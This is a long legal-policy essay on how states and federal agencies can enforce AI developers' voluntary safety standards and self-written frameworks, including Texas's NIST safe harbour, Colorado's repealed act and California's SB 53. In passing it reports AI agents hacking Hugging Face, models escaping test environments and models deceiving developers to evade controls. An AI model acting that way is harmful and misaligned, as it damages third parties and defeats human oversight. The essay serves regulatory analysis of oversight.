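OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the investigation. Even with the legal power to demand records, an official can spend months arguing over them.

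When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company had already signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments, such as an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). An attorney general with a signed agreement can rely on its terms without having to prove that a website misled anyone.

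### Negligence: a voluntary standard as evidence

Someone injured by a company can sue for negligence by showing that the company did not take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Statutes need not define reasonable care, so courts often look at what others in the industry do.

The leading case concerns two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, which were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when the barges sank in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. No law required tugs to carry radios, and most owners did not supply them. In 1932 a federal appeals court still found the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an industry's usual practice is strong evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

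An injured person can therefore cite a developer's failure to follow a voluntary AI standard, and a developer that did follow it can cite that in its defence, but neither fact settles the case. Courts often treat a company's breach of its own safety rules in a similar way. The Cato Institute raises the possibility that the accord will become an industry standard that courts apply even to a new company that never signed it. The accord would not support a deception claim against such a company, because the company would have promised nothing.

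Negligence requires harm, so a company isn't liable under it for a risky release that turns out well. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, the kind cyberattacks often cause.

### Statements to investors

Federal securities law forbids companies, whether private or listed, to mislead investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company's claim that outsiders test all its models could be important in this sense, since a disaster with an untested model might wreck the business. To prove fraud, investors generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Investors can more easily hold a company liable for false statements in the registration documents for a public share offering.

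Safety disclosures to investors often take the form of warnings. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that they were not told of the risks. But in a 2021 case about Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. An AI developer that warned its models might escape a test environment would be in a weak legal position if it already knew that they had.

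### The untested model

In the test case, the developer promised outside testing of every new model and then released one without it. An FTC lawyer would have little trouble showing that this promise was a representation. It is express, has no exceptions and appears under the company's own name. It is also more specific than the accord, in which the companies describe outside assessment of their controls rather than a test of each model before release, so a signatory could release an untested model without clearly breaking its commitment.

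If the promise was still on the website when the model went on sale, it also became misleading that day. The developer could not defend itself by saying that its own staff had tested the model, because it had promised testing by outsiders. It might point to a clause in the framework that let it change its practices. That would help if it had announced the change before the release, but much less if it had said nothing.

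The main dispute would be over whether the promise was material. The developer would argue that hardly any customers read safety frameworks and that none chose its chatbot because of one. The lawyer could rely on the presumption that express claims are material, and look for better evidence in the company's files, which the FTC could demand. Such evidence might be a sales presentation that quoted the promise to a hospital or a bank, or an internal message showing that the company published the promise to win over nervous customers.

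Nobody could yet sue for negligence, because the model has harmed no one. If it later harmed someone, the broken promise would be useful evidence, but that person would still have to show that an outside test would probably have caught the fault. Investors might have a claim if the developer had repeated the promise while selling them shares and they could show that they lost money because of it.

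California's attorney general could ask for penalties immediately. The FTC would probably be limited to an order at first. If that order only banned false claims about testing, the developer could comply by deleting the promise.

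## How can a statute give legal effect to a standard that stays voluntary?

A legislature can write a voluntary standard into a law that binds only certain companies. It can also protect companies that follow the standard from liability, or make the standard a condition of selling to governments and to regulated customers such as banks. This choice affects what officials can check. If the law adopts the standard, they can compare a company's conduct with the text directly. If it only offers protection from liability, they can usually examine compliance only after a company claims that protection. When the standard is a condition of sale, the customer does most of the checking.

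### Writing the standard into the law

A law can require people to follow an outside document by naming it, without reprinting its text. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The document becomes binding on the companies the law covers but stays voluntary for everyone else.

A US federal agency that incorporates a standard into a regulation must give the document's title, date and edition, state that it is a requirement, and explain where to get a copy, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits approval to one edition: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included". If an agency incorporated NIST's AI framework and NIST then revised it, companies would have to follow the old edition until the agency amended its regulation.

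State legislatures can refer to a fixed edition of a voluntary standard or to its latest version, and Texas did both in 2025. *S.B. No. 1964* requires a code of ethics for public bodies that buy or use AI, and the code's guidance must align with "AI RMF 1.0", the 2023 edition of NIST's framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which covers businesses, refers to the "most recent version" of a NIST document.

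If a statute refers to a fixed edition of a standard, companies know exactly what to follow and legislators can read it before they vote, but the edition can become outdated. The Just Security essay on standard-setting gives the example of the 1978 federal guidelines on testing job applicants, which were written with paper-and-pencil tests in mind but still apply to employers who use AI hiring tools. A reference to the latest version stays current, but whoever edits the standard can then change the effect of a state's law without further approval from its legislature. In July 2025, for example, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI framework.

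How closely a business must follow an outside standard also depends on the statute's verb. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers (businesses that use an AI system) to run a risk programme that aligned with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar document. Montana requires businesses that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk framework that only "considers" outside standards, according to Fryc, while a New York bill would require a policy that "conforms" to one. An official could treat a missing step as a violation under the New York wording, but a Montana business could probably justify the omission with a memo explaining why it had considered the step and rejected it.

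### Protection for companies that follow NIST

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability, wholly or partly, if it followed a named standard. The company can ignore the standard, but then it loses the protection.

The Texas act has been in force since 1 January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can sue under it. Its section 552.105, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, provides that a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers its own violation through "an internal review process" and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, the 2024 supplement to the framework. Substantial compliance with another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework for managing AI risk also qualifies.

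This is much narrower than a promise that companies following NIST are safe from lawsuits. The company must have found the violation itself, and it needs to have followed the NIST profile only if it found the problem through an internal review. The act also protects a company that learned of the violation from users' feedback or from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), without requiring it to follow any framework.

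Most of the act's bans on private companies also depend on intent. A company may not build or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A company usually knows what it intended without an internal review, so the defence will mostly help companies whose employees broke the law without telling management.

The attorney general can demand information before any lawsuit, but only after someone submits a complaint through the office's website alleging a violation of the act. The demand can cover how the company measures a system's performance, its known limitations, its safeguards after release, and any other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. If the attorney general then finds a violation, the company gets written notice and 60 days to fix it. A company that fixes the problem and documents the repair cannot be sued over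 it.

Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would have offered developers protection from product liability suits if they tested their systems in line with industry practice and sent the attorney general a data sheet, including red-teaming results. Every company that wanted protection would have had to give the state this evidence up front, whereas Texas sees it only after a complaint.

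### What claiming the NIST defence would involve

Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to rank job applicants. One of the company's engineers, to please a client, instructs the model to mark down applicants over 50. An internal review finds the instruction in March, and in April a rejected applicant complains through the attorney general's website.

The attorney general investigates and sends the notice. The company removes the instruction, but the attorney general decides that this cannot undo the harm to people who have already lost jobs, and sues. Each violation that a court finds incurable carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. The company responds that it follows NIST's profile and found the problem itself.

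| What the company must show | What it would produce | What the attorney general can contest |
|---|---|---|
| It discovered the violation through an internal review | The dated report, and messages showing who ordered the review and why | Whether the review came before the complaint, and whether an accidental discovery counts |
| It followed an accepted document | The edition of the profile it used, or another framework | Whether a newer edition had replaced it, or whether the other framework is really "recognized" |
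| It substantially complied | Test results, named staff and decisions matched to the profile's suggested actions, with reasons for any it skipped | Whether it skipped the actions most likely to catch this fault, and whether staff wrote the records afterwards |
| The defence covers everything the state asks for | Legal argument | Whether a court may still order the company to change its conduct when it owes no penalty |

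The dispute would probably centre on the word "substantially". NIST's profile lists about 200 suggested actions for 12 kinds of risk, and NIST does not expect every organisation to take all of them, so counting the actions the company took would not settle the question. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help the company, but only if it covers the part of the business that built the ranking software.

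The Texas chapter does not assign the burden of proving this defence, although courts generally expect defendants to prove the defences they raise. The act also presumes that a company used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". That presumption may help companies very little, because the act's bans do not impose a duty of reasonable care.

A company can also decide that the defence isn't worth using, because it would have to show a court how it tests its products and what its own review found. A large developer facing a single $200,000 penalty might prefer to pay it.

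### Colorado's defence disappears

Colorado had written a stricter version. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024) required a company to discover and cure a violation. The company also had to comply with the latest version of NIST's framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, or with a substitute that was at least as strict as the act or that the attorney general had designated. The company carried the burden of proof. The attorney general could separately order a deployer to hand over its risk management policy and impact assessments within 90 days, without waiting for a complaint.

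None of this came into force. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect. The new act covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Businesses must tell people when they use such a tool, explain adverse decisions, offer human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years. Rice (2026), in *SB 189*, compared the two texts and found that the revision removed the risk management programme, the impact assessments and the defence based on recognised frameworks.

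Business lawyers disagree about how much companies lost. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that clear-cut duties reduce the need for a defence, and that companies can stop "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks". Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) advises companies that built such a programme to keep it as good governance, but warns that "the statute no longer rewards it".

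The attorney general also lost the chance to read a company's risk policy and compare it with NIST's text, which the 2024 act would have allowed. The records that companies must keep under the new act concern notices, software versions and individual decisions, so officials will learn much less from them about how a company manages risk.

Those checks may also be delayed. xAI sued over the original act in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Jones Walker reports that, under a court order both sides requested, the attorney general will not investigate or sue over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, which it had not done by late October. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so they may bind Colorado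 businesses for some time while no state official can enforce them.

### Reaching developers through their customers

A government can refuse to buy from a developer that does not meet a standard. The developer can decline the contract, but if it signs, the standard binds it as a contract term.

The US Defense Department has long used contracts to make cybersecurity guidance binding on its suppliers. The contracts require them to follow SP 800-171, a NIST document on protecting sensitive information. The contract clause originally referred to whichever edition was in force when the department invited bids. In May 2024, as NIST was about to publish a new edition, the department told its buyers to keep using the old one to give contractors time to adjust.

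A supplier that lies about meeting a contract standard can be sued as well as lose the contract. The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and lets whistleblowers start the case. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110 on the controls in NIST SP 800-171. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company did not correct the figure for almost a year. It agreed to pay $4.6 million in March 2025. No law required American companies in general to follow SP 800-171, but MORSECORP had promised to follow it in return for payment.

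Governments can use the same method for AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract over an uncorrected breach of those terms. Developers that do not sell to the federal government can ignore both principles. The order also shows that a buyer can use purchase conditions for aims that have little to do with preventing severe harm.

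Supervisors of private businesses can put indirect pressure on developers. PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, reported that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Like the American bank examiners, the ECB could do this under its existing supervisory powers. But the demand concerns attackers who use AI, so it affects a developer mainly when a bank's defences depend on that developer's model.

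Financial supervisors can sometimes inspect a bank's outside suppliers as well as the bank. Under the Bank Service Company Act, American regulators can examine certain services that an outside firm performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. Congress wrote that law with bookkeeping and cheque processing in mind, so a developer could dispute whether it covers access to a general-purpose model. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is clearer. It requires a bank that relies on an outside technology service for a critical function to have a contract that lets both the bank and its supervisor inspect the supplier.

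According to Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, SR 26-2, American supervisors' recent guidance on managing the risks of banks' models, excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that wants one of the few leading models may also have little power to demand special terms from its developer.

### Who wrote the rule, and who can read it?

Critics object that these laws let outsiders legislate. American courts are most suspicious when a legislature gives a private group power over other people. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court ruled against a similar arrangement that let a foundation run by cotton growers charge other growers for boll weevil eradication.

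A safe harbour is easier to defend than either law, because ignoring the standard is not itself a violation and because NIST is a public agency. The objection is stronger against a law that requires companies to follow the latest edition of a document from a private body such as ISO, since ISO's committees could then change a legal duty without a vote in any legislature. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by naming a fixed edition, or by having an elected official choose the standards, as Colorado's 2024 act allowed and the New York bill proposed.

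Critics also object when a statute leaves the details to government. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left much of its substance for a government department to write later. The bill died in 2025 after sustained criticism. According to the Just Security essay, critics felt unable to judge a law whose actual rules had not been written.

A separate problem is that some standards cost money to read. NIST publishes its framework free, but ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001. The price is trivial for an AI developer but matters more to a journalist or an injured customer who wants to check a company's claim to follow the standard. For federal regulations, the rule on obtaining copies helps a little, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a non-profit group could post privately written standards online once agencies had incorporated them into law. That ruling is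 less helpful for a standard that appears only in a safe harbour, because nobody has to follow such a standard.

### Can a company tell what the standard requires?

American law also requires fair notice, meaning that a company must be able to tell what is forbidden before the government punishes it. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside findings against the broadcasters Fox and ABC because regulators had not warned them that brief swearing or nudity would break the rules.

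Texas can use a vague phrase such as "substantially complies" without failing this test, because it punishes the underlying violation, such as intentional discrimination, and not a departure from NIST's profile. The company also gets a written notice naming the provision and 60 days to respond. The vagueness does make the defence less valuable, since a company cannot know in advance whether its programme will be good enough.

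Arguments about notice continued in Colorado after the state removed the framework. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The promise does not bind later enforcement decisions, and the state has not defined the phrase. The Chamber wants either at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties, or a written policy in the rules. The request for predictability is reasonable, but the 12-month wait would also delay protection for people whom the systems reject.

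The most serious objection is that many AI standards describe a process without requiring a particular result. A company could follow NIST's profile carefully, record every decision and still release a dangerous model. The Just Security essay proposes a useful test: a regulator should be able to judge a company against "something other than the provider's own choices". NIST's framework does poorly on this test because each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. China's GB/T 45654 does much better because it sets a 90 percent threshold for acceptable output, although a precise threshold can still measure the wrong thing.

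Process standards leave evidence. Even an official who cannot say how safe a model ought to be can find that the company skipped a test it had planned, or that a manager overruled the result. For severe risks, where experts have not agreed on numerical limits, this may be the most an official can check. Evidence of this kind is a weaker reason for letting a company escape liability altogether. The Texas act partly avoids the problem by requiring the company to have found its own violation, so good paperwork alone does not protect it.

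### The untested model

The Texas act does not require anyone to test a model, so the developer in the test case did not violate it by skipping the outside evaluation it had promised. It therefore needs no defence and has no reason to show the attorney general how it follows NIST's profile.

The attorney general could still investigate if somebody complained that the model violated one of the act's bans, for example by intentionally encouraging crime. The developer might then have to hand over its internal test results, which would reveal that the outside test was missing. That omission might not defeat a NIST defence, because NIST's framework accepts assessment by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system instead of independent assessors. The developer could therefore satisfy the framework while breaking its own stricter promise.

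A customer's contract offers a better chance. If a federal agency had bought the model on terms that repeated the promise, it could demand the test or end the contract. If the developer had knowingly and falsely stated in a bill that the test had taken place, the government could also sue under the False Claims Act. A bank's supervisor could ask why the bank was using an untested model, and might press it to stop. Even then, the developer could keep selling the model to everyone else.

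## What can US states check once a developer must publish and follow its own safety framework?

In California, a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework also breaks state law. The attorney general can ask a court to fine it without showing that it misled or hurt anyone. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws gives officials a right to enter a developer's offices, read its full test results or examine a model. Officials can compare what a company promised with what it later published, but for anything else they depend on employees, subpoenas or a lawsuit.

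### A rule that the company writes for itself

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law does not directly require outside testing, but a company whose framework promises outside tests must arrange them. A competitor whose framework promises less has fewer obligations. Texas uses a document that NIST wrote, whereas under SB 53 each company writes the framework it must follow and can revise it.

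The act requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The framework must also cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a company that says in its framework that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 has probably made that standard binding on itself. But the act sets no minimum for any topic, so a developer could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses them.

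Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors responded to opposition by dropping the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use much of California's wording. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

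| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but the framework duty starts on 1 January 2028 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; framework duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
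| Duty to publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | Same, but the framework must give its practices "in detail" | Same as California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| Duty to follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| False statements | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith | Same | Same |
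| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
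| Power to inspect | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act; officials get a redacted copy of the audit report |

Lawyers' summaries of these laws sometimes omit or misstate important points. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists SB 53's penalties but omits the one for a developer that breaks its own framework. Mondaq (2026), which reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July, says New York's law covers only models costing more than $100 million in computing and uses a threshold of 100 casualties. Neither figure is in the amended text, which, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed in March 2026.

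Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents and publish a short report with each model, but the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to larger developers.

Non-binding federal guidance can also become binding under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. If a developer then declares that it will follow that document instead, any failure to meet it violates the state act. New York has a similar clause. Illinois's clause covers its whole act, but only for federal documents that also require independent audits.

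### What an attorney general could prove from public documents

The simplest violations are visible on the company's website. If a large developer has published no framework, or one that skips a required topic, a screenshot is good evidence. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Saved copies of old web pages would show whether the framework changed.

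The report that accompanies each new model is more useful. The developer must publish it before or at the time of release, so a late report is easy to prove. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil its framework. An attorney general can compare this with the framework. If the developer promised in its framework to run a certain test on every model and the report shows that nobody ran it, the report is evidence that the developer broke its framework.

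A false-statement case usually needs more evidence than public documents. Two such documents may contradict each other, but the company can reply that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time. Rebutting that would probably require internal messages.

Officials can learn least from public documents about how well a developer tested its model. A summary may report that the model stayed below a danger threshold, but officials cannot tell from it whether the testers tried hard enough or whether a manager overruled them. The developer may also redact anything necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, but the act does not require it to show that text to the state.

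### Where the state cannot look

No clause in SB 53 lets an official enter premises, question staff, demand the results behind a summary or run a test on a model. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can subpoena records in an investigation under a general power separate from SB 53. He used that power on OpenAI around the start of October 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

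SB 53 makes that general power more useful. A developer that breaks its own framework now violates state law, so records that would show a breach are relevant to an investigation, much as the salt companies' pricing records were relevant to the FTC's earlier order. But a subpoena can only obtain existing records, so a state cannot use one to make a company run a test it skipped.

A lawsuit can reveal more, because each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, a radio interview with Myrow (2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said California's suit could lead to a fuller account of what happened and to court-ordered safeguards. Myrow added that the fuller account depends on the case not settling before trial.

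States can also learn about violations from employees. California and Illinois protect workers who tell the attorney general that their company has broken the act, but only "covered" employees, whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester who knows that an outside evaluation never happened would probably qualify. A contractor or a salesperson would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. New York's act does not include these protections.

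Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether any of the three laws would have required OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that the duty arguably did not apply, and thought the hardest condition to meet was showing materially increased catastrophic risk.

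Their main objection is that a developer must already understand an incident well before it knows whether to report it, although reporting is meant to produce that understanding. Even when an incident is reportable, the report needs little more than a date and a short description. They want agencies to be able to investigate and to write more detailed reporting rules. New York's act partly grants the rule-writing power, since its new office can consider requiring more information after an incident.

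### Enforcement so far

The attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The law had taken effect seven months earlier, and her committee oversees the subject.

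The public learned most of the details of the hack from OpenAI and from outside investigators it chose to admit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a report in late August. OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, though it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An official would need to answer those questions to decide whether a company had followed its framework.

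In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only when such capability was combined with the ability to act independently over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general has not announced a case. If OpenAI's reading is reasonable, an attorney general would find a case hard to win, because the company wrote the rule and no regulator has issued an interpretation.

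Bonta's suit against OpenAI in November relied on older laws. He may have wanted an injunction and repayment of profits, which SB 53 does not offer, so the suit does not prove that SB 53 is useless. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight. None of the three framework laws would give him that.

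In August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The requirement would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

### Will companies promise less?

Like deception law, a duty to follow a framework gives companies a reason to promise less, and SB 53 limits this only a little. A developer must address the ten topics and publish its reasons for a material change, but it can still weaken its framework.

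Critics often point to Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its unilateral commitment to pause training or deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The new version provides for a delay if the company believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, and it adds regular public risk reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that stopping alone while competitors continued would not help anyone. Anthropic also cited the lack of federal legislation and the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities.

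The timing fits the theory, because SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier, but the rest of the evidence fits less well. Anthropic had supported SB 53. In December 2025 it had also published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Weakening the voluntary policy would have done little to reduce its exposure to fines, at least if the company is right about which document counts.

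Developers had also loosened their frameworks before any state could fine them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The next month Anthropic narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Competition explains these changes at least as well as fear of the law does.

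A few revisions at two companies cannot settle the question. Companies choose which reasons to publish, and a lawyer's advice to delete a risky sentence would normally stay private. Comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026, at developers inside and outside SB 53's thresholds, would give better evidence, though there are few such companies.

Splitting safety commitments between documents may matter more than weakening them. A company can put cautious language in the framework it publishes to satisfy the law and keep its more ambitious promises in a policy it calls voluntary. An attorney general could answer that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the company's label should not decide which promises bind it. That reading is plausible, but a court might prefer the company's clear distinction.

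### California's proposals of November 2026

On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that would replace much of this system. The four experts who wrote them included Gillian Hadfield, who had criticised leaving decisions about acceptable risk to bodies that do not answer to voters. According to Random Lengths News, the experts recommend that the state set baseline standards for every company and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could then check developers against a public rule, and a company could no longer reduce its obligations by promising less in its own framework.

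CalMatters describes the other main proposals:

- The state would license the private verifiers that test models and could revoke their licences. It would also consider assigning verifiers to companies, which now choose their own.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, down from 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
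- Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design more AI.

The shutdown power would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which allows fines but no market restriction, although a shutdown could not recall published weights. The proposals also postpone the hardest work, which is writing standards precise enough to test against.

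None of this is law, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but he did not promise the same for state-written standards in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### Free speech

The duty to publish is the part of these laws most open to a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of two state laws on this ground. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to write assessments of how their services might harm children.

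A developer could argue that whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is just as much a matter of opinion. California could answer that states may require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their own products, and that each company decides what its framework contains. The state's argument looks stronger for facts such as a release date or whether an outsider tested the model than for a company's view of how dangerous its model is.

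The duty to follow a framework is safer from constitutional challenge than the duty to publish one, because it governs conduct. The ban on false statements falls somewhere between the two. Fraud has no constitutional protection, but the ban covers any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, even one in an essay that sells nothing. The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements reduces this problem. If a court struck down only the duty to publish, the other duties could survive, but officials would lose most of the evidence they now use to check compliance.

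### Federal preemption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so if Congress passed a clear ban on such state laws, the state would not have to contest preemption.

Congress has repeatedly considered barring states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed a new attempt through the annual defence bill, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. Congress passed the defence bill without the measure.

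In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and limit some broadband funding for states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force still needs a legal ground that a judge will accept, such as an existing federal law or the constitutional limits on states burdening interstate trade. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the order alongside the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations, in which the administration asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

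Some bills in Congress would give federal officials more power than any state has. One would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. Another, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day.

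Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. The worst result for enforcement would be a law that preempts the state acts without creating a federal inspector, because nobody could then fine a developer for breaking its framework.

### The untested model

Suppose the developer in the test case earns more than $500 million a year and trained its model with more than 10^26 operations. If it had used less computation, the framework duties would not apply to the model, however capable it was.

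California's attorney general would have a strong case. The framework promised an outside test of every new model, the act requires the company to comply with its framework, and nobody outside the company tested this one. The developer also had to publish a report on the model that covered outside evaluators' involvement. If the report said there was none, the developer admitted the violation. If it claimed an outside test, it was false, and if it left the subject out, it was incomplete. The attorney general would not have to show that the promise mattered to any customer, although that would be the main dispute in an FTC case.

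The developer's best defence would be that it had changed its framework before the release. The act allows 30 days to publish a change, so a company could drop the promise, release the model the next day and publish its explanation weeks later. But the old promise would still have been on its website when the model went on sale, and the attorney general could call that misleading. The developer could also argue that the promise was in a voluntary policy outside its official framework.

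The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2 percent of the developer's yearly revenue. SB 53 does not let the state demand the missing test or suspend sales. But a breach of SB 53 is an unlawful business practice, so the attorney general might get a court order under the Unfair Competition Law requiring the company to keep its promise.

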